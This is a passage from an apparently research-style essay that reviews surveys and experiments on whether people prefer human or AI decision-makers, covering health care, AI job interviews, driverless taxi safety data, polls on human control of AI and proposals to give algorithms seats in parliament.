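Gallup's *Americans turning to AI to supplement healthcare visits* (2026) reports that 25% of Americans have used AI for health information or advice, mainly to supplement their care. But *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that 60% of Americans would feel uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment.

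People often like what AI writes. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), 275 Australians compared two summaries of a medical consultation, one by AI and one by a clinician. About 71% would rather have received the AI's summary, and 62% found it more empathetic or patient-centred. The AI's summary was more popular even among people who thought AI had written the clinician's. But the study tested only one pair of summaries, and *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) found that language models' weaknesses in structure and sensitivity became clearer in longer conversations.

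Patients can like a machine's writing and still prefer a human source. *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians* reports an experiment in which people found human physicians more credible and easier to relate to than AI, although both gave the same diagnosis and explanation. People did not prefer AI even for stigmatized conditions, where Longoni and colleagues, in their 2020 reply, had expected many patients to prefer algorithms.

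A choice experiment in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* compared how much participants valued a clinician with how much they valued better AI. Participants chose between medical visits with different features, and the researchers estimated how much each feature raised the chance of choosing a visit.

| Feature of the visit | Increase in the chance of choosing it |
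|---|---|
| A clinician oversees the AI | 18.4 points |
| The AI performs as well as a general practitioner | 19.1 points |
| The AI performs as well as a specialist | 24.8 points |
| The AI performs better than a specialist | 32.5 points |

AI that outperforms specialists therefore raised the chance of choosing a visit more than a clinician's oversight did. But upgrading the AI from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's added only 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than a clinician's oversight added. Most people in this experiment would apparently not give up the clinician for that upgrade alone. They may have wanted the clinician to catch mistakes, keep them company or make the decision, but we can't tell which from their choices.

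*Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, which studied conversations before surgery, provides the clearest sign that patients would accept something worse to have a human. Patients preferred lower-quality information from a physician to "significantly better" information from an AI without physician contact. This held both for patients whose consultation involved ChatGPT and for those who spoke only to a human. However, the question was about who should inform the patient, and it did not mention the medical harm that worse information might cause. The result is therefore better evidence that patients want human contact than that they want a human to make the decision.

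Adding a human also works less reliably in medicine than in the court experiments. A review, *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, found that most patients preferred a physician who uses AI to either a physician or AI alone, although some would trust AI alone, especially if it was more accurate. But *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine* describes an experiment by Chen and Cui with 1,762 US adults, in which mentioning that a physician used AI reduced trust and willingness to seek care. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* also describes mixed results from earlier experiments. Patients may worry that a doctor who uses AI is less competent or attentive, and a more accurate machine might not relieve that worry.

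### A right to a human

In June 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins University released a survey of 2,122 US adults. According to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026), most wanted a legal right to deal with a real person. Support was 79% for medical and mental health care, 76% for legal proceedings, 74% for education and essential services, and 73% for government. It was also 79% for cases in which an AI "decides against you". Support crossed party lines and included the people who viewed AI most positively. Christopher Honey, one of the researchers, was surprised that daily users of AI also wanted regulation.

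The survey's results refer to "the legal right to interact with another person, rather than an algorithm". Wanting this right is a weaker preference than wanting a human to decide, because someone can have a right without using it. A patient who is happy with an AI doctor may still want the option of seeing a human if something goes wrong. People may also support the right for the sake of others, such as an elderly parent who struggles with computers.

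Interacting with a person also does not guarantee that the person has any authority. A clerk who listens sympathetically and explains a program's decision but cannot change it might satisfy the wording. By contrast, in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, Ognyanova describes people as fairly comfortable with AI having a role but not with letting it make the final call, which is much closer to a demand for human authority.

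Even a right to a full human review can leave most decisions to the machine. If a program decides 1,000 benefit claims and refuses 200, and 50 of the refused claimants ask a human to decide again, the program's decision still stands for the other 950 claims. The office has respected everyone's right to a review, but someone who wanted a human to decide every claim would regard this as a failure.

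The right is harder to apply in a dispute between two people, because one side cannot have a human judge while the other has a machine. It also depends on disclosure, because claimants cannot ask for a human if they do not know that a machine decided. In a June survey of 1,737 US adults by Pew Research Center (2026), 81% said that a healthcare provider should tell them if it uses AI to make a diagnosis.

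The Johns Hopkins figures do not show how many people would keep the right if it meant higher taxes or longer waits, or whether they would use it if the machine made fewer mistakes. Support for the right is still meaningful because, unlike a personal preference, a legal right obliges every court and clinic to employ people whom some users will never need. But someone could support it only because they distrust the machine's performance.

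### What a better machine could provide

The wish for a specific explanation is probably the easiest of these for a machine to satisfy. An unsuccessful applicant can check the stated reason and may learn what to change, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The explanation also has to be true, but the experiments could not test this because their deciders were fictional. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia warn that a court could placate people with false explanations or with long hearings that change nothing.

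Machines could also give people more individual attention. A program has time to ask a patient about every symptom, and it could show how her answers affected its recommendation. If uniqueness neglect is the main obstacle, such attention should make patients less resistant once they believe the machine uses what they tell it. In the 2019 experiments, describing the care as personalised was enough to reduce resistance, but patients with a serious illness might want more proof.

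A hearing is harder to assess, because people may want both to inform the judge and to have the judge recognise them. Speaking to the algorithm raised participants' ratings of John's procedure about as much as speaking to a human did, contrary to the idea that people would find such a hearing meaningless. Participants had read that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions, so they may have valued the hearing only as a way to give the algorithm information. But Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also cite research showing that people apply social rules to computers, for example by rating a computer more favourably when they enter the rating on that same computer. A polite and attentive machine might therefore give some people a sense of recognition, whether or not it recognises them.

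Improving the machine cannot satisfy a patient who wants another human in the room, or a defendant who thinks only a person may send him to prison. A hospital could meet the patient's wish by having a nurse sit with her while a machine makes the diagnosis. The defendant needs a judge who can reject the machine's recommendation, and a judge who is less accurate than the machine will sometimes make the result worse by rejecting it.

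## What job applicants and taxi passengers choose when the machine is on offer

Most participants in the studies of courts and clinics only imagined a decision. Some job applicants and taxi passengers now make real choices between a person and a machine, and live with the results. But the person and the machine also differ in waiting time, price and novelty, which makes these choices harder to interpret.

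### An AI that interviews job applicants

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied job interviews at PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service workers in the Philippines for American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 13,557 of the 67,056 eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter and 40,103 to a telephone interview with an AI voice agent. The other 13,396 could choose between the two. The AI used the recruiters' interview guide and asked its own follow-up questions. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would evaluate the interview and decide whether to hire them.

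In a survey, 61% of the firm's recruiters predicted that the AI's interviews would be of lower quality, and 48% predicted that fewer of the people it interviewed would stay in the job. In fact, the AI's interviews were of higher quality, and more of the people it interviewed stayed.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
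| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Offers rose by about one percentage point, a relative increase of 12%. Because the researchers assigned the interviewer at random, differences between applicants are unlikely to explain the increase. The AI covered more topics per interview (6.8 on average, compared with 5.5), which may have given recruiters more information. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

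### Why most applicants chose the AI

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. This is surprising given a 2023 Pew survey that Wang and colleagues cite, in which about two thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. But the applicants were in the Philippines, they chose two years after the survey, and the AI would not decide whether to hire them.

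Convenience probably explains much of the result. Applicants could talk to the AI at any hour, including right after they received the invitation, while a recruiter had to find time for them. The procedure also favoured the AI. The AI telephoned applicants who did not respond to the invitation, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted, so some of them chose while they were already talking to it. Among people who applied remotely, 82% picked the AI, compared with 69% of those who came to a recruitment centre, where a recruiter asked them in person. A clear majority still chose the AI at the centres, where its advantage in convenience was smaller.

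Applicants may also have chosen the interviewer who would make them look better. Those who picked the AI later scored somewhat lower on the language and analytical tests than those who picked a human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a later model of this strategic choice by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, who warn that employers could treat the choice itself as a sign of ability. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* adds that some applicants may have expected an AI to be fairer. In a later survey, 3.3% of respondents interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a human.

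Applicants could have had any of these motives without believing that the AI was the better interviewer, and they could not have known that its interviews led to more offers, because the experiment was still running. Their choice therefore shows that most of them did not mind talking to a machine when it suited them. In about 5% of the AI's interviews, however, applicants refused to go on talking to an AI, even though they were applying for a real job.

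### A human still made the hiring decision

In all three groups, a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer. The 78% who chose the AI were choosing only who would interview them, so we can't infer whether they would accept an AI with the final say. The AI did influence the outcome, since its questions determined what the recruiter learned. But recruiters could discount its interviews, and to some extent they did, giving less weight to the interview scores and more to the language test than when they had conducted the interview themselves.

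In 2026, Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems. The systems differed in whether the AI decided alone, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), whether applicants could appeal, and other features. Job seekers were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human made the decision. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% had about the same effect, at 28.5 points.

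The advantage of a human was 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20% and 23.9 points at 30%. If job seekers wanted a human only to catch errors, we would expect the advantage to rise with the error rate. Nothing suggests that it did, though the drop at 30% may be a product of the statistical model. The right to appeal to a human was worth about 16 points, and its value hardly changed with the error rate, even though the most obvious use of an appeal is to correct mistakes.

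One comparison complicates this evidence that job seekers prefer a human decider. In some systems, the AI first screened out applicants and a human decided only among the rest. Applicants rejected by the AI never reached a human unless the system offered an appeal or a human option from the start. Yet job seekers valued these systems only 3 points less than those in which a human decided every case with the AI's advice. They may not have noticed the difference, or the word "human" may have reassured them, much as a judge's brief review satisfied participants in the court experiments.

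The two studies are compatible. An applicant can prefer to be interviewed by an AI at midnight and still want a person to read the transcript and decide. A firm could test whether applicants would give up the human decision by telling a random half of them that the AI will also make the decision, giving everyone the error rates, and seeing how many still choose the AI. Employers might find that some human review is an inexpensive way to protect their reputation. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, describes two studies in which people thought better of an employer if a manager reviewed applications that an AI had rejected.

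### The crash record of driverless taxis

A driverless taxi makes decisions that can kill, and no human in the car can overrule it. It is a real counterpart to the 2018 vignette in which people rated a human driver far above a computer program. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs the best-documented service. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

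Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. It covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
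| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The company counts its crashes from reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. It estimates the human rate from police records and mileage in the same areas, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For the first row, it also allows for an estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The human rate covers all drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. The mileage data do not allow a correction for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow.

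An independent study found a smaller but still large advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, counted only crashes that people would typically report to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles for 2021 to 2024. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the injury crash rate was 81% lower and that the overall advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but the sample was small. The study's abstract, in *Rise of the machines*, limits the findings to the cars examined, so it does not show that other companies' cars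 are equally safe.

Passengers could look up Waymo's figures at any time, and the insurers' study from July 2026 onwards, but nobody made sure they had read either before getting in. In an experiment, researchers tell participants how well the machine performs. People who ride may be relying on friends, news reports or an earlier trip, and people who refuse may remember one widely shared video of a crash. Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of state road safety officials, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

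### Attitudes among people who have and have not ridden

Few people have tried driverless taxis, even where they are common. In a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026, only 5% had used one during the period the survey asked about (MyNewsLA, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). Most doubted that the taxis were safe. These widespread doubts are consistent with the millions of rides taken, because a small share of a large population can take that many.

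YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most reluctant, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most Londoners felt uncomfortable, although they tended to believe that such cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. People who expect the cars to be safe one day may think they are dangerous now, so their discomfort does not necessarily show a preference for a human driver.

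Americans seem increasingly willing to ride in robotaxis, as we would expect from the fall in aversion across consumer experiments. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reports that attitudes are warming, though many people are still not ready to give up control completely. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that during 2026 more Americans would consider using Waymo, even though their impression of the company worsened.

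Comparing riders with non-riders does not isolate the effect of experience, because people who already trust the taxis ride first. Suppose that 20 of 100 residents trust the taxis before they arrive, and that only those 20 ride. A later survey would find that every rider trusts the taxis and that no one else does, although nobody has changed their mind. To measure the effect of riding, researchers could offer free rides to a random half of a group of residents and later compare the two halves, keeping those who turned the offer down in the half that received it.

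The interview experiment comes closer to such a test because applicants were assigned to the AI at random. Those interviewed by the AI were about as willing to recommend the firm as those interviewed by a human (8.97 and 8.84 out of 10). They found the conversation less natural but equally fair, and were equally optimistic about how AI would affect them at work. One short conversation with an AI therefore seems to have had little effect on people's general views, though only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and those who disliked the AI most may not have responded.

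Riding in a taxi could have a stronger effect, but passengers can learn almost nothing about crash rates from it. In Waymo's figures, the chance of a crash that injures someone on a five-mile trip is about 1 in 53,000 at the human rate and about 1 in 300,000 at Waymo's rate. Nearly every trip ends safely in both cases, so a passenger who feels reassured after ten uneventful rides has become used to the car but has gained little evidence that it is safer. Participants in the forecasting experiments, by contrast, saw an error after almost every forecast. This may be one reason familiarity could help driverless cars even though it hurt the forecasting models.

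### How much safer the car has to be

*Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018) concluded from surveys of stated preferences that the public would tolerate the cars only if they met the threshold in its title. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan ran three studies with 4,566 participants to find out why people demand so much. They found that consumers were reluctant to adopt the cars unless they met extremely high standards, and attributed this to algorithm aversion and the better-than-average effect, which is most people's belief that they are more skilled than most others. Both biases proved hard to overcome.

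Bonnefon explains the second bias in an article for Inverse. A car that is slightly safer than the average driver would benefit average and below-average drivers. But if only 2% of drivers think they are below average, only those 2% will want it.

This belief can be mistaken for a desire for control. In a hypothetical example, the average driver has 4 injury crashes per million miles and a self-driving car has 2. Maria is an average driver but believes that she has only 1.5, so she refuses the car. A researcher who knows the true rates would see her accept 2 extra crashes per million miles (4 − 2) and might conclude that she does so to stay in control. By her own estimate, though, she is avoiding 0.5 crashes per million miles (2 − 1.5). Her refusal is performance distrust based on overconfidence, and she may place no value on control at all.

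For Maria to think the car as safe as she is, it would have to cut the average crash rate by

1 − (1.5 ÷ 4) = 62.5%

She would therefore make a demand that looks extreme even if she cared only about safety. If the car improved to 1 crash per million miles and she still refused it, she would be accepting 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 more crashes per million miles by her own estimate. Only then would we need another explanation, such as that she enjoys driving or doubts the car's figures.

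Waymo's current record makes this kind of overconfidence hard to justify. To think herself safer than Waymo, someone who accepts the figures would have to believe that she has less than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes (0.67 ÷ 3.77 ≈ 18%). That is hard to believe even of an excellent driver, because she cannot prevent other people from hitting her. The 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths also exceeds the 2018 threshold of 75%, although that threshold concerned deaths alone, and deaths are too rare for 271 million miles to give a precise rate. If the stated threshold were a good guide to behaviour, and people knew and believed the record, most of their unease should be gone, but many probably do not know the record.

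Overconfidence should also matter less in a taxi than in one's own car. Someone who would otherwise call a human driver gives up no control by choosing the machine, and her own driving skill is irrelevant. Companies that offer both driverless and human-driven taxis could cleanly test whether people prefer a human decider by letting passengers choose between the two at the same price and waiting time.

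### Choices that people can take back

Real choices show that many people who might tell a pollster they are wary of AI will use it when it saves them time, so researchers should not treat discomfort as refusal. But use is also a poor measure of consent, because people who need a job cannot always avoid employers that use AI. In the study by Wang and colleagues, job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 on average, while their intention to apply to employers that use it averaged 3.24. About 8% doubted its legitimacy and intended to apply anyway.

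The choices in this section were also easy to reverse. A passenger who dislikes a driverless taxi can take a different taxi home, and an applicant can look for work elsewhere. The passenger also decides where the taxi goes. Neither machine can fine people, imprison them or change the rules they live under, and its power over them ends with the ride or the interview. Someone could reasonably accept these machines and still reject one they could never dismiss.

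Pedestrians and other drivers have less choice, because they share the road with the taxis whether or not they ride in them. They seem to benefit, since Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians where human drivers would have had about 93. But cities and states decide whether to allow the cars, and residents want conditions attached. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) describes a November 2026 poll in which Torontonians would let Waymo test its cars only with a human driver behind the wheel. *Poll* (Ardary, 2026) reports that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. These residents may only be asking for protection against crashes, but they are using the power to decide together what the machines may do and to withdraw permission later, which no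 single passenger has.

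## Support for human control of AI and for government by algorithm

The Torontonians who want a human behind the wheel of Waymo's test cars are asking for control over one kind of machine on their own streets. Pollsters have also asked whether people want AI in general to stay under human control, and whether they would let it help govern their country. The answers seem to conflict, because large majorities of Americans want human control, yet about half of the Europeans in one survey would give an algorithm seats in parliament.

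### Polls on human control

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 US adults by telephone and online between 24 and 28 September 2026. About 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points and similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. The parties differed more on the speed of AI development, which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans considered too fast.

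Participants rated each goal separately, so they could call human control extremely important without considering what they might have to give up for it. About as many wanted the government to protect workers, and most also wanted it to help the economy grow and limit environmental harm. Participants did distinguish between goals, however, since only about half called technological innovation important.

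"Human control" can also mean several things. People may want engineers to be able to switch off a dangerous system, humans to make the decisions on benefits and prison sentences, or the public rather than a few companies to determine how AI develops. The last wish is clearly about self-rule, but it is directed against other humans. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reports on another September poll, in which half of the voters surveyed said AI was moving too fast.

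Fear of harm seems to be a common reason for wanting control. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but would rather slow AI development than stop it. In an Associated Press interview, truck driver Ron Theusch mentioned both the killer robots in *Terminator* and the self-driving trucks that might take his job.

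In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither political party to handle AI well. Many people who want human control therefore seem to distrust the humans who are most likely to exercise it. Some may prefer control by independent experts, since 86% in the Quinnipiac poll would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

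These answers do not distinguish fear of dangerous AI from a wish for self-rule. Someone who thinks a powerful AI would probably hurt people, but would happily let it govern if she were sure it wouldn't, would tell a pollster that human control is extremely important. So would someone who would refuse to live under an AI government however kind and competent it was. To tell them apart, the pollster would have to ask them to suppose that an AI governs better than people do, and none of these questions did so. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, but they did not say what they would want if the AI turned out to be safe.

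People can want human control of AI and also want AI in government. If voters could give an algorithm some seats in parliament and take them away at the next election, they would still have the final say. The Americans who want human control and the Europeans who would give an algorithm seats in parliament may therefore disagree less than it seems.

### Seats in parliament for an algorithm

According to Quartz's *Could AI make better policy than politicians?*, researchers at IE University in Spain polled 2,500 European adults about AI in politics in January 2019, before chatbots came into wide use. A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. The university announced the result under the title *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. That title overstates the result,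 because someone can favour letting an AI make a few important decisions and still want politicians to make the rest.

The university's next well-known result came in May 2021, from a survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries. According to Pérez-Ortiz's *Will AI replace policymakers?*, participants considered whether to replace some members of parliament with an algorithm that would use participants' data to maximise their interests. The title of IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* is again a rather bold summary of the answers. The table combines figures from NBC Washington and from Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021).

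| Place | Majority view on giving seats to an algorithm |
|---|---|
| China | 75% in favour |
| Europe as a whole | 51% in favour |
| Germany | 54% against |
| Netherlands | 56% against |
| United States | 60% against |
| United Kingdom | 69% against |

If the researchers surveyed about 250 people in each country, each national figure has a margin of error of about 6 points. Opinion in Germany could then have been evenly divided, and the European majority of 51% is also too small to be sure of. The difference between China and the United Kingdom is much too large to be chance, but we can't tell from these figures whether it reflects different views of AI, different views of parliaments, or different beliefs about what is safe to tell a pollster.

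The two surveys also don't show that support doubled between 2019 and 2021, because the questions were different. The 2019 question was about letting an AI make important decisions about the country. An algorithm with some of the seats in parliament, as in the 2021 question, would have less power because the human members could outvote it.

The 2021 question was easy to agree with for other reasons too. Many people would like fewer politicians regardless of what happens to the seats, and an algorithm that works to maximise your interests sounds like a loyal and competent representative. The researchers could have measured how much of the 51% came from enthusiasm for AI by asking some participants about simply abolishing the seats, and others about giving them to human experts or to citizens chosen by lot. If these proposals had been just as popular, support for the algorithm would mostly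 have reflected dissatisfaction with parliament.

### Trust in AI or anger at politicians

IE University's own researchers suspected that respondents were complaining about politicians. TechCentral reports that Diego Rubio, who directed the centre behind the surveys, said the 2019 result probably had to do with growing mistrust of governments. His colleague Oscar Jonsson attributed the 2021 result to a decades-long decline in belief in democracy, according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). Both explanations are plausible, but the survey question did not test them.

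More recent evidence comes from the Global Dialogues, online surveys in which about 1,000 people from around 70 countries answer questions and vote on each other's opinions. The Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public input into AI, runs them several times a year. Agnew, its research director, reports that about 37% of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* puts the share at nearly 38% in the fourth round, in 2025. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that agreement rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025, but with samples of this size a rise of a point or two could be chance. The rise did not continue in the organisation's more recent figure, which was 36.6%.

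The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* instead gives 58% for almost the same question. This is probably a mix-up, because the organization's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives 58% as the share of people who trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The lower figure is safer to use. Trust also differs from expected performance, since someone can think a chatbot is more honest than a politician without expecting it to run a country better.

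The statement about better decisions compares AI with politicians, so people can agree with it because they think highly of AI or because they think very little of politicians. The index suggests that both matter. It reports that 55% of people trust AI chatbots, which resentment of politicians could not easily explain. But people trust family doctors and public research institutions even more, and trust politicians less than any of these, so they do not seem to prefer machines to humans in general. Only about 34% trust the companies that make the chatbots, which would matter a great deal if one of those companies supplied an algorithm that held a seat in parliament.

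People who are angry with their representatives may also want more influence for themselves, an option that IE University's question did not include. In the ninth round of the Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project asked participants how they would most like their community to make decisions. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4% wanted a human to do so. The most popular answer that the organisation reports, at 49.7%, was for people to make the decision themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues. Nearly half of participants (48.7%) said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say was that their view would not change anything.

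Participants were open to help from AI. For decisions about spending local taxes, 47.8% wanted help from AI and 28.0% wanted help from humans. More also wanted help from AI than from humans with local services, everyday administration and rules for online content. About 38% would use AI to look for common ground whenever it might be useful, but only 13.5% would base new policies or rules on the common ground it found. Most people seem to distinguish between letting AI help and giving it authority, as did the patients who accepted AI advice but wanted a doctor to decide.

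The 3.7% and 8.4% count against a simple preference for human deciders. If people mainly objected to machines, many more should have been content to let a human decide for them. The answers fit better with a desire for decision autonomy or collective self-rule. It is hard to say which, because "we decide" means something different for a community than for an individual. People who want to decide with the help of AI may be imagining that their own opinion will win, and may like the arrangement less once their neighbours have outvoted them.

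### Paying for a say in how taxes are spent

An experiment in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel 2026) supports this suspicion. Political scientists distinguish between input legitimacy, which a government gains by giving citizens a part in its decisions, and output legitimacy, which it gains by solving their problems. Engel and his colleagues wanted to know which of these people care about. Participants earned money through a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax. The tax went to organisations on a list of ten, which the researchers had chosen so that most participants would like some and not others.

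By default, a random draw picked the organisation that received the money. Participants could pay a small amount to replace the draw with a vote. In one version, the most popular organisation received everything. In another, the top three shared the money. In the third, organisations with more votes received more money. Participants paid more for the versions that gave them more personal influence, and paid their taxes more honestly under those versions.

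Engel concludes that participants wanted a say mainly as a way to send the money where they wanted it to go. When asked which organisations they expected to be popular, most correctly believed that others would choose organisations they themselves liked. This gave them a practical reason to prefer a vote to a random draw.

If this is true of politics generally, much of the support for self-rule should disappear once an AI reliably produces the results people want. The experiment doesn't show that, though, because the alternative to voting was a lottery, which nobody would expect to choose well, and not a wise and impartial decider. People who want a good result may also want a say for its own sake. An experiment can isolate that wish only if voting brings no better results than the alternative, as in the studies of individual control premiums in which people chose between two equally attractive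 lotteries.

### Letting an algorithm redistribute income

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) studied whether people would rather have a human or an algorithm redistribute earnings, as governments often must. They recruited 212 people in Hamburg, almost all of them students, and paid them according to the results. Twenty acted as human deciders. The other 192 earned tokens by winning a coin toss (luck), counting zeros in a grid (effort), and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test (talent). The study included all three because people disagree about which of them justify unequal incomes.

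The researchers then paired the participants and showed them what each had earned. Both said whether they wanted a human or an algorithm to redistribute the tokens between them, and if they disagreed, chance determined whose choice counted. The human decider was a stranger who received a fixed payment and an instruction to "make a fair decision". The algorithm used a survey of 506 people in the United Kingdom and Germany about what was fair. For example, when one participant had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, about 76% of respondents would have left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with that probability.

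Participants each made this choice in six different pairs, and chose the algorithm 733 times out of 1,152, or 64%. Chugunova and Luhan expected people to prefer the algorithm mainly when the human could be biased. To test this, they had everyone choose a favourite painting at the start, and told some participants which painting their partner and the human decider preferred. Earlier research had found that even a shared taste in art can make people favour their own group. The information made no difference, with about 63% choosing the algorithm without it and 64% with it.

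This is quite different from the vignettes of Bigman and Gray, in which people objected to machines making moral decisions. The stakes were much lower, since participants earned an average of €8.72. Participants may also have liked the algorithm because it represented the views of hundreds of people rather than one stranger. Chugunova and Luhan doubt that participants were avoiding the risk of getting an eccentric individual, because their choice was unrelated to how willing they were to take risks. But people can prefer many opinions to one for other reasons, for example because it seems more democratic.

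After making all six choices, participants learned what each decider had done and rated the decisions on seven-point scales. They rated decisions by humans about a quarter of a point higher for both fairness and their own satisfaction, even after the researchers accounted for the results. Getting the decider they had asked for did not affect the ratings.

Some of the algorithm's decisions were also incoherent. It decided separately about each kind of token, so it could share out what one player had earned through effort but let the other keep the winnings from a coin toss, which no common principle of fairness supports. This happened in 13% of its decisions and 3% of the humans'. Incoherent decisions were rated 1.38 points lower for fairness, whoever made them. They therefore lowered the algorithm's average rating relative to the humans' by about (0.13 − 0.03) × 1.38 ≈ 0.14 points, in addition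 to the quarter of a point.

Chugunova and Luhan expect a more consistent algorithm to eliminate the difference in ratings, but their figures make this doubtful. A consistent algorithm would recover the 0.14 points, but the quarter of a point remains when human and algorithmic decisions are equally coherent. This remaining difference may reflect a small preference for human deciders that people notice only when they look at a particular decision. Participants also finished choosing before they saw any results, so we do not know whether they would have picked the algorithm again. In the forecasting experiments, seeing an algorithm at work put people off.

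Neither decision-maker belonged to the participants' community or was accountable to them, and the participants could not dismiss either one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these students did not insist on a human when an outsider had to divide their money. It does not show whether they would have preferred to agree on a division between themselves, because they were not given that option.

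### The same budget from politicians and from AI

Researchers have also measured legitimacy directly by asking people to evaluate a political decision and the process behind it. In April 2019, 572 members of a German survey panel read a short text about the European Union's annual budget. One group read that EU politicians set the budget. Another read that an AI would set it alone, using all available data to deliver optimal results. The third read that politicians would pass a budget that the AI had suggested. All three groups saw the same chart of how much money went to each policy area.

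Participants answered on five-point scales. The table shows how the two arrangements with AI compared with politicians deciding alone. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| What participants judged | AI alone | Politicians following AI's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Whether citizens could take part and have influence | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Whether the process was fair and appropriate | −0.35 | −0.07* |
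| Whether it would achieve the EU's goals | −0.22 | −0.08* |
| Whether they accepted the budget | −0.35 | +0.03* |

In the last row, people were less willing to accept an identical budget when an AI had set it alone, so they cannot have been objecting to how much went to farming or research. Distrust of the AI's performance could still explain part of the difference, since participants also thought the AI was less likely to achieve the EU's goals, despite reading that it would deliver optimal results. They may have doubted that claim, or feared what the AI would do with later budgets.

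The biggest difference was in how much influence people thought citizens would have. Participants were asked only whether people like them could influence the process, not whether they minded lacking influence, so the difference may not reflect concern for self-rule. Citizens do have less influence over a budget if no elected politician decides on it. Participants did not think they had much influence over EU politicians either, rating it 1.90 out of 5.

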